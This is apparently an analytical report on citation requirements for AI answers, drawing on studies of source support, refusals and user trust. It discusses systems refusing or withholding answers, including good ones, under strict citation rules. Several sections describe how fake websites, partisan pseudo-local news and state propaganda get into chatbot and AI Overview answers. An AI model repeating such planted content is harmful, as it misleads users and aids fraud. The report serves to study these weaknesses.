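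The defence therefore works for readers who study the source and judge it for themselves, but not for those who treat the existence of a supporting source as strong evidence. Showing the pages that conflict with the answer would reduce the problem, but a format that requires only supporting sources leaves them out.

A model that bases its answer on the document it cites can repeat the document's errors, even when it would have been right had it ignored the document. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and told them to follow it even against their own knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo" and cited the document.

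Basing an answer on the page makes it more accurate only when the page is more reliable than the model's memory, as it often is for recent events. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to an article in the Miami Herald, Google's AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" of his death. A Daily Mail story directly beneath the reply was headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

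## When the cited source is itself wrong or unreliable

A model that reads a page correctly and bases its answer on that page will repeat the page's errors. Checking whether the page supports the claim can't catch these errors, because the two agree. The six supported but false claims in the invented ledger are errors of this kind, and finding them requires evidence from outside the cited page.

### A company described only by its own website

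In July 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described a case its reporters came across while investigating a Texas businessman. He had registered a company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, and a website in its name listed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage at six hubs around the world. This puzzled the reporters, who had found that he was struggling to fund a single refinery.

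When they asked Google what the company was, its AI Overview presented the company as a real business. When they searched for an award that the website said the company had won, the overview listed the company among the "recent notable recipients" and praised its rapid expansion. Both answers probably came from the same website, even though the second seemed to confirm the first.

The reporters exposed the site by checking its details elsewhere. They found no trace of its executives. Its phone numbers were dead, and other listings assigned the Texas numbers to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message inviting the user to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The reporters traced the domain, which dated from 2026, to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Hostinger took the site down after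 ProPublica asked about it. The company the site claimed to represent is a real legal entity, but everything on the website appears to be fictional, and the reporters could not find out who built it or why.

These answers would have passed a check of whether the cited source supported them, since the website existed and made the same claims. Requiring a source would not have helped either, because one was available.

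Google said that AI Overviews surface reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that an uncommon search term may have no high-quality page. That explanation is fair, because nobody publishes a page to say that an unknown company has no oil terminals, so there was no accurate page to compete with the false one. ProPublica also mentions a BBC reporter who published a made-up article naming himself the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim.

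The same weakness can help a fraudster. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man posed as a San Francisco 49ers player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women became suspicious and searched for him online. According to a court document, his false social media posts led search engines and AI to state "occasionally" that he was a 49ers player.

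### What is easy to find and quote

A citation requirement favours claims that somebody has published in quotable form. People with something to promote have a reason to publish such claims, while many well-established facts have no publicity value.

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district care about affordability. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. ChatGPT's statement may be true, but it is about who published the most detail, when NPR had asked who cares about affordability.

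The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat, and NPR could not find out who runs them. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, as Huo notes, so a system can cite web pages without promoting sites like these.

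NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a broader audit in September 2026. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them at length. The analysts chose 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered.

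Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the partisan sites, usually along with other sources. In 7.7%, the partisan sites were the only sources cited in the body of the answer. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The share of answers citing at least one partisan site ranged from 29.2% for xAI's Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. With 24 answers per chatbot, the smaller differences between products mean little.

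The analysts picked subjects that the sites had covered, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. The figures measure citations, not false statements, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out.

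The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think the gap may be due more to how often the sites publish than to political bias in the chatbots, since the left-leaning sites publish far more. If so, a publisher can get more citations by publishing more, whether or not its stories are accurate.

Governments can exploit this too. An article in Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that imitate legitimate media and tailor their material to rank well in search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. In a 2025 NewsGuard audit, chatbots gave wrong answers to 35% of prompts about false news claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

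Where promoters have flooded a subject with pages, having a source can make a claim less likely to be true. The Bayes calculation in the previous section assumed that a page was far more likely to support a true claim than a false one. Suppose instead that a model has a 30% chance of finding support for a true claim and a 60% chance for a false one. If 80% of its claims are true, only 67% of those with a source are true. A rule that deleted every unsourced claim would then make the answers less truthful.

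### The quality of sources in Google's AI Overviews

These cases show how bad sources get into answers, but not how often. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study from May 2026, rated the sources that Google's answers cite. It ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days that spring. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them, with 61,212 citations in total.

The researchers scored the cited websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The cited sites averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary search results on the same pages. Half of the ordinary results but only 14.2% of the citations led to social media and other platforms for user-generated content, which explains part of the gap.

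The comparison changes when it covers only the top results, which users may be more likely to read:

| Search results included | AI Overview sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The averages for AI Overviews vary because each row covers a slightly different set of searches.)

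The citations were therefore more credible than the first page as a whole, but slightly less credible than its top three results. The scores cover only 60.4% of the citations, and a new website like the one for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals probably wouldn't have one. Trending searches also tend to be about widely covered subjects, so the study is weak evidence about obscure ones, where a false page competes with fewer others.

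The researchers also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and about 1.4% had cited pages that disagreed with each other. The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would be about 5.3%.

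Errors in the sources show up in the study only where cited pages disagreed, which happened for 1,367 claims. When two pages conflict, at least one is usually wrong or out of date.

### What independence means for truth

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that source quality and support are "largely independent", meaning that claims are about as likely to match credible sources as ones that aren't credible. Seo and colleagues found a similar result when they compared misrepresented pages with unsuitable ones.

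The paper gives no coefficient for this relationship, however, and its figures by subject suggest that support rates and source scores may be related. Health, politics and science had the highest support rates, between 91.8% and 94.8%, and their sources scored slightly above average. Shopping and technology had lower support rates, 85.9% and 89.4% after the researchers removed searches for live information, and their sources scored well below average. Subjects differ in many other ways, so the two could still be independent within a subject, but these figures make the finding of independence less secure than the counts.

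If quality and support are independent, deleting every unsupported claim leaves the share of claims that rest on unreliable pages unchanged. An invented example shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose the cited pages support 90% of claims, and 80% of the pages are reliable. Supported claims are false 2% of the time if the page is reliable and 20% if it is not, while unsupported claims are false 40% of the time. Then

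P(false) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) + 0.1 × 0.40 = 9.0%

A developer could improve support, the choice of sources, or both:

| Invented example | False claims |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.0% |
| Every claim supported | 5.6% |
| Every source reliable | 5.8% |
| Both | 2.0% |

In this example, a citation requirement that worked perfectly would remove more than a third of the errors. Every claim would then have a page supporting it, but more than one in twenty would still be false, and lowering that rate would require better sources.

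### Contested subjects

Source quality matters most where false claims circulate widely. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four chat assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, local issues and the Russia-Ukraine war. The researchers put each claim to each assistant in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it.

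They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of about 8,000 news sites, and used a language model to judge whether the sources supported the assistants' statements:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated sources that were credible | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Rated sources with low credibility | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
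| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements supported by any cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements supported by a credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

About 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but it cited so many sources that 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. In conversations about the war, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

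The gap between the last two rows suggests that some statements had support only from sources without a credible rating. But the judge assessed credible sources separately, and for Qwen Chat's health answers it found more statements with credible support than with any support, which should be impossible. Small gaps between the rows are therefore weak evidence.

Low-credibility sources can affect much of an answer. When Qwen Chat cited at least one, they supported about 60% of its factual statements. The user's wording seemed to matter less. Low-credibility sources made up 1.8% of the sources GPT-4o cited for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it, a difference within the margin of error.

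GPT-5's sources were more often credible when it reasoned at length before answering. In the 58 of 600 conversations where it did so, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. However, the system controlled when it reasoned at length, so the questions may have differed too. The tests date from the second half of 2025, and assistants that reason more often may now do better.

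The assistants probably did better on these claims than they would on new rumours, which fact-checkers have not yet covered. Fact-checkers had already debunked every claim in the test, so the assistants could usually cite a refutation, and between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations were to fact-checking sites.

Vykopal and colleagues did not score whether the answers were correct, and citing a bad site isn't the same as repeating its claims. An answer might reasonably link to a propaganda outlet to show that a false story came from there. The distinction mattered in a test NPR ran with NewsGuard, where AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, but chatbots failed less often (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026).

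NPR counted a chatbot as failing if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true, and a search engine as failing if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Because these standards differ, the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can cite an unreliable site without adopting its claims.

Good-looking sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of 12,542 chatbot answers, mostly about news and public affairs. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes the company's statement that answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain buried errors. The statement gives no figures to support this claim. Answer length may explain the link, since a long, detailed answer has room for more citations and more mistakes.

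### How models react to a citation in the prompt

Citations in a model's input can also change which claims it accepts. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) added references to true and false statements about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each reference gave an author, a publication and a year, in formats such as "According to [source]...". Some references were real and others invented, and each kind was paired with both true and false claims. The researchers also tested each claim without a citation.

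They gave these prompts to seven models, and another language model judged the responses with the correct answer in front of it. Every model made more errors on true claims when the prompt included an invented citation, typically by denying the claim:

| Model | Error rate on true claims with an invented citation | Increase over no citation (points) | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
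|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear change |

Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by between 2.8 and 15.6 points.

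Llama, GPT and Claude became more likely to reject claims with invented citations, whether the claims were true or false. Khurana and colleagues describe this as deference to authority, but it looks more like suspicion, since a model that deferred to a citation should be more likely to accept the claim the citation is said to support.

This suspicion may be partly justified. If a researcher named Smith never wrote about France, the sentence "According to Smith, Paris is the capital of France" is false as a report of what Smith wrote. The judge gave each response a single yes-or-no label, so it might have counted an objection to the invented reference as a denial of the fact.

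Two details fit this explanation. Error rates were highest for general knowledge, reaching 78% for Llama, and an academic reference looks out of place beside an everyday fact. Even the "real" references there came from unrelated papers in science, law or medicine. The second detail is that the format opening with "According to" was among the two worst in five of the seven models, while giving only a name and a year did the least harm in six.

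The experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion that citations make retrieval systems less accurate on claims they would otherwise handle correctly. Its prompts contained a reference but no text from the source, whereas a retrieval system gives the model the page itself, so the model can check what the page says. The prompts also left out hyperlinks, and most of the models were small.

The greater danger with a retrieved page may be that the model accepts too much of it. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xie and others, which found that models readily accept coherent outside evidence even when it contradicts what they learned in training. A well-written false page can be coherent too, so models may accept it.

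The finding on prestige may be more relevant to retrieval. When the researchers varied the invented publication from obscure to elite, error rates differed by less than four points and in no consistent direction. If a website's standing has as little effect on models, they will give the Kalamazoo Beacon as much weight as an established newspaper.

Schuster and others, also cited in the paper, found in 2026 that models prefer information with institutional backing, but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. Such repetition is easy to arrange. According to Bot Mutiny, each of the ten House candidates promoted by the Beacon and its sister sites was also the sole subject of a second website, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate.

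## What goes unsaid or unanswered under the requirement

Many true claims aren't stated on any page, so a system that must cite everything may leave them out, replace them with quotations that don't quite answer the question, or refuse to answer. It can still easily cite a false claim that somebody has published.

### Two kinds of coverage

A developer can raise citation coverage (the share of statements with a citation) by making the system say less, but this may lower answer coverage (the share of questions still answered or true claims still delivered). Suppose an answer contains ten true sentences and only six have citations. Deleting the other four raises citation coverage from 60% to 100%, but the reader loses four true claims.

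Researchers use "coverage" for several quantities, so their results are easy to misread. Menick and colleagues use it for the share of questions their system attempts. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) uses "citation coverage" for the share of sentences that their cited sources fully support, which Liu and colleagues call citation recall. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" for the share of a benchmark's reference citations that appear in the answer.

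### True claims that are hard to cite

Some answers follow only from several sources together. One of Worledge and colleagues' test questions asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. One source describes Enrique Dawi as Argentine and another describes Reg Traviss as British. Neither contains the answer, "no", so software that checks one source at a time will find no support for it. Checking combinations soon takes much more computation, since 20 pages form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

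The same difficulty can arise with a single source when a claim depends on a calculation. The source on Dawi gives his dates as 1927 to 1988 but doesn't state his age at death, which must have been 60 or 61. A claim that he died at 60 or 61 passes Rashkin and colleagues' test, but it would fail a rule that requires a quotation stating each claim.

Negative claims are even harder to cite a source for. If nobody has ever tested a certain herb against a certain disease, there may be no page that says so. The system could truthfully report that it searched and found nothing, but it would have no page to cite.

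Writers also leave out common knowledge. The writer of a Hindi news story about a car crash in Kanpur doesn't need to say that Kanpur is in India, so a model that is allowed to cite only that story can't support the statement. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that whether a sentence needs a citation depends on common knowledge and on the user, but still expected one for every factual sentence.

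Other facts are in documents the system can't open. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC yet correctly answered 90.4% of multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories. Other sites therefore usually carried the same facts.

A substitute source can mislead a model. A BBC Hindi story put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a model described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%. The researchers blame search ranking, but a blocked page could cause the same error.

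### What quoting costs

Worledge and colleagues measured what users lose when a system has to quote its sources. They gave GPT-4 extracts from sources and had it build answers mostly from word-for-word quotations. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer in three versions. The paraphrased version had to keep all the information. The "entailed" version could condense the quotations and draw conclusions from them, but add nothing else. The "abstractive" version could also add information from memory. Annotators rated the usefulness of answers to 480 questions and checked the citations.

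| Version | Average length (words) | Sentences with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% |

Answers seemed more useful but became harder to check as the model gained freedom to depart from the quotations. Even when it only paraphrased them, annotators took more than 40% longer to check a sentence.

Quoting was especially harmful when an answer depended on several sources. The researchers examined 40 quoted answers to such questions that had scored below the top mark for usefulness, and 52.5% of them gave the relevant facts but not the conclusion. The answer about the two films, for example, listed only the directors' nationalities.

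Quotations can also lose their context. For a question about who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoted answer included "she had a recurring role as Colleen Donaghy" but never named the actress. The abstractive version included her name, Elaine Stritch.

Most of this loss comes from requiring quotations rather than from requiring support. When a quoted answer missed the top usefulness rating, the entailed version received it 89.6% of the time. The share of fully supported sentences was only five percentage points lower in the entailed answers. These ratings are impressions, because annotators often didn't know enough to judge whether an answer was correct. The results also come from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

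### Citing while writing or afterwards

A developer can avoid losing claims by letting the model write freely and adding citations afterwards. Saxena and colleagues compared this with citing while writing, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Their benchmarks included FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and ALCE, which Gao and colleagues built. Each cell gives citation correctness, then coverage:

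| Benchmark and method | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, advanced systems | 94%, 27% | 77%, 74% |
| FEVER, plain retrieval | 77%, 70% | 67%, 75% |
| ALCE, advanced systems | 21%, 37% | 42%, 75% |
| ALCE, plain retrieval | 32%, 34% | 34%, 62% |

(The paper's text gives 75% where its results table gives 77%.)

"Correctness" here doesn't mean that the answers were true. It combines the precision and recall of the citations, measured against the benchmark's reference citations:

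correctness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The 94% comes from a precision of 100% and a recall of 88.1%. That recall is hard to reconcile with a coverage of 27.2%, because the paper defines both as the share of reference citations that the system gave. Perhaps recall included only the claims for which the system gave a citation.

The choice of systems also explains much of the contrast on FEVER. The advanced system that cites while writing also reasons step by step, while the one that cites afterward also searches repeatedly and verifies its citations. With plain retrieval, where the systems differ mainly in when they cite, citing while writing scored ten points higher in correctness and only five points lower in coverage.

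On ALCE, adding citations after the answer was written did better on both measures with either method. But a version that did this without any retrieval scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the score of any system with retrieval, which casts doubt on the scores.

Worledge and colleagues had much less success with adding citations after the answer was written. When GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's software then looked for sources, only 43.4% of sentences had full support. The figure was 15.0% for Google's Gemini, which adds some of its citations afterwards. Most of the sentences without full support had no citation at all.

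To learn whether timing affects accuracy, researchers would have to count the true and false claims in each version, and neither study did so.

### Strict formats and missing sources

In the FullCite experiment, Yeginbergen and colleagues' software returned "Cannot answer using provided documents" when the model failed to produce a valid citation after up to three retries. Refusals were rare when the researchers only asked for citations, and much more common when software enforced them:

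| Questions | Prompted | Repaired | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.2% | 41.7% | 56.6% |
| BioASQ | 0.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| ExpertQA | 0.1% | 17.9% | 17.6% |

The researchers had already discarded about 350 examples from ASQA and 500 from ExpertQA because the documents contained no explicit evidence. One discarded example paired the question of who won the Battle of Philippi in the American Civil War with a short biography of a general that didn't give the result. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining ASQA documents also lacked explicit evidence.

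A refusal did not necessarily mean the evidence was weak. In one case the model wrote "culturally responsive" where the document has "culturally responsible". The repair method accepted the quotation and corrected it, but the constrained version would have made the model start again.

Refusals may explain all of the drop in ASQA scores under strict enforcement. If a refusal scores about zero, the remaining constrained answers averaged about 29 (12.5 ÷ 0.434), compared with 26.7 for the prompted answers.

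Systems also decline to answer when the search finds nothing suitable. Worledge and colleagues' source-based systems declined 44 of 300 questions that required a search for sources, while GPT-4 answering from memory declined four. In about 32 of the 44 cases, the search had found no source that answered the question. The source-based systems declined none of another 300 questions for which the benchmark supplied sources containing the answer.

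### Declining when the evidence is weak

GopherCite, from 2022, could decline to answer when its answer and evidence looked poor. Menick and colleagues trained a scoring model on 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared. The model used each answer and its quotation to predict which answers people would prefer. GopherCite generated 16 or 64 candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score. If that score was below a set threshold, the system replied "I don't know".

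The researchers counted an answer as good if raters found it both plausible and supported. Declining about 30% of questions raised the share of good answers among those attempted from 80% to just over 90% on Google search queries. On explanatory questions from Reddit, the share rose from 67% to just over 80%. These percentages imply roughly the following for every 100 questions:

| Questions | Good answers withheld | Bad answers withheld | Good answers given | Bad answers given |
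|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 17 | 13 | 63 | 7 |
| Reddit questions | 11 | 19 | 56 | 14 |

More than half of the answers withheld on search queries were good. Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. If a good answer earns one point and a bad one loses a point, withholding lowers the total for search queries from 60 to 56 but raises it for Reddit questions from 34 to 42. These counts are rough, since the tests used only 115 search queries and 121 Reddit questions, and they measure whether answers were supported rather than whether they were true.

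### Search tools that rarely declined

GopherCite declined questions because its developers added a threshold. Requiring sources doesn't by itself make a system decline to answer, as a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed in March 2025 (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). The researchers took 200 excerpts from articles by 20 news publishers, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results. They then asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

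The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. The share ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses, and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

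Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so declining to answer would often have been reasonable. But identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual task, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

These systems are now old, and a search in early December 2026 found no exact repeat of the test. The nearest evidence on refusals is an October 2025 study of AI assistants and news by two broadcasting organisations, the EBU and BBC. It found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses, most often with sourcing. Heise's *European Broadcasting Union* reported that the assistants' refusal rate had fallen to 0.5%. In January 2026, CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* reported a Wired test in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás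 Maduro.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* gives a better picture of accuracy. In February 2026 its researchers told six chatbots to cite any sources they used, and the chatbots answered 88.1% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news correctly. Each question had one correct option and four wrong ones, but no "I don't know", so the score doesn't measure abstention. On a later day's questions, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them.

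The researchers also altered one fact in some questions, so that a careful system would have to object to the question or recover the true facts. Stanford HAI reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave a correct final answer only 55% of the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 46%. A model can therefore notice that a question conflicts with the evidence and still answer it wrongly. Explicitly allowing a model to be uncertain may help more than demanding sources, as it did in Naboulsi's closed-book experiment.

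### Whether every claim needs a source

A narrower requirement could apply only where readers most want a source. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which should have a citation. The 2,596 usable pairs covered eight categories, such as medical content, vague wording and jargon.

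When medical sentences were paired with sentences from each other category, people chose the medical ones between 57.3% and 75.9% of the time. They chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time and sentences containing a person's name 51.7% of the time, barely more than chance.

Ando and Harada gave eleven models the same choices. Mistral Small picked sentences with numbers only 48.0% of the time, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human rate. Most models too often picked sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". Llama 70B picked these 74.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for people, probably because its training data contains so many of these labels.

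Participants had to pick one sentence from each pair, so the experiment shows which sentences people would cite first, but not whether each sentence needs a source. Only one person judged each pair, so it's also unclear how much people agree.

Prioritizing citations for medical claims and numbers makes sense, because medical errors can do serious harm and readers can quickly check a number against its source. But the claims that readers want cited aren't necessarily the ones that models get wrong. Exempting all reasoning and common knowledge would also let a model leave doubtful claims uncited.

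A workable compromise is to require sources for the facts behind a conclusion, but not a source that states the conclusion itself. For the two films, the answer could say "no" and cite a source for each director's nationality. The reader could then check both facts and whether the answer follows from them. Worledge and colleagues' entailed answer nearly did this, but it left out the source that calls Dawi Argentine.

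## What citations do to confidence, trust and liability

A citation can influence readers who never open it. Confidence is how sure an answer sounds, trust is how much the reader believes it, and accuracy is the share of its claims that are true. Confidence and trust can both be high when accuracy is low. In the Tow Center's test, for example, ChatGPT misidentified most of the articles, but its answers rarely expressed doubt.

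The number of false beliefs that readers take away depends on both accuracy and trust:

share of claims that are false and believed = P(false) × P(reader believes the claim | false)

A citation requirement could reduce the share of claims that are false and still leave readers worse off by making them more trusting. In the invented ledger, the requirement cut that share from 20% to 17.6%. If readers believed 80% of the false claims before and 95% afterwards, the share of claims that are both false and believed would rise from 16.0% to 16.8%. It would rise whenever readers believed more than about 91% of the false claims afterwards. The outcome therefore depends on how much citations raise trust and whether bad citations raise it less than good ones.

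### Three studies of trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five.

The citations were numbers in brackets, and hovering the mouse over one showed a web address. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others saw addresses picked at random from the results of searches for earlier participants' questions. The researchers call the first kind valid, although they did not check that the pages supported the answers.

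Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, and that five citations raised trust no further. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Ding and colleagues also conclude that even random citations raised trust compared with none. However, the main text directly compares these two conditions only for random citations that participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust and uncited answers 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance.

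The lower trust in random citations is a little puzzling, because a random citation looks exactly like a valid one until the reader hovers over it, and participants hovered over citations in only about a tenth of the cited answers. But 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, and perhaps those who found one irrelevant address also distrusted later answers. The difference may also be less certain than it appears, because only 87 people saw random citations and the analysis seems to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten.

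*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Everyone saw the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another group of 785 saw them with clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias.

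References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, about 1.5% of the scale's range, and the gain was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects. Trust ratings don't translate directly into the share of claims people believe, but an effect this small seems unlikely to cancel a large improvement in accuracy.

To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in each of seven answers, using a broken link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the other links in each altered answer were still good.

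A better example of misplaced trust arose by accident. When Li and Aral collected the answers, they found that the one on government policy to fight inflation was wrong. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Although the title would have alerted a careful reader to the error, adding references significantly raised trust in the answer, as it did for two other subjects.

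In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which answers people choose when they use language models with web search for their own purposes. Visitors to a public website asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

The researchers estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning, using a model of this form:

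log odds that A beats B = strength of model A − strength of model B + β × (feature in A − feature in B)

β measures how strongly a feature is associated with votes, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers. People tended to prefer answers with more citations (β = 0.21). For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. One extra unit on the study's normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.33 for supporting citations (β = 0.29) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (β = 0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

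Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or more detailed, and people preferred longer answers too. Many of the irrelevant citations were nearly relevant, such as a page on a related subject or one from which the model drew too strong a conclusion, so a voter would have had to read closely to notice.

Voters' preferences among sources don't match reliability well either. Answers that cited social media or community sites such as Substack won more often than expected, and answers that cited Wikipedia won less often. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for news.

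### Why the results differ

The studies disagree about whether people notice bad citations, but they tested different kinds:

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral | Miroyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | Every address came from an unrelated question | One link was broken or irrelevant | Real citations that did not bear on the claim |
| Outcome | Trust in one answer | Trust in one answer | Choice between two answers |
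| Design | Random assignment | Random assignment | Correlation |
| Result for bad citations | Less trust than valid ones | No detectable change | Nearly as many votes as supporting ones |

The most likely explanation is that people who look at a citation react to obvious errors but overlook less visible ones. They can spot a web address on an unrelated subject by hovering over the link, but they have to click a broken link to discover that it's broken, and they have to read a page on the right subject to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Most unsupporting citations in real products lead to pages on the right subject, so Ding and colleagues' result probably overstates how well readers' trust adjusts to them.

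The studies' findings also conflict on whether more citations increase trust. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but in Search Arena, answers with more citations won more votes. Ding's participants saw one answer at a time, while Search Arena shows two side by side, which makes a difference in the number of citations easier to notice. Voters may also have preferred something that accompanies more citations, such as broader research.

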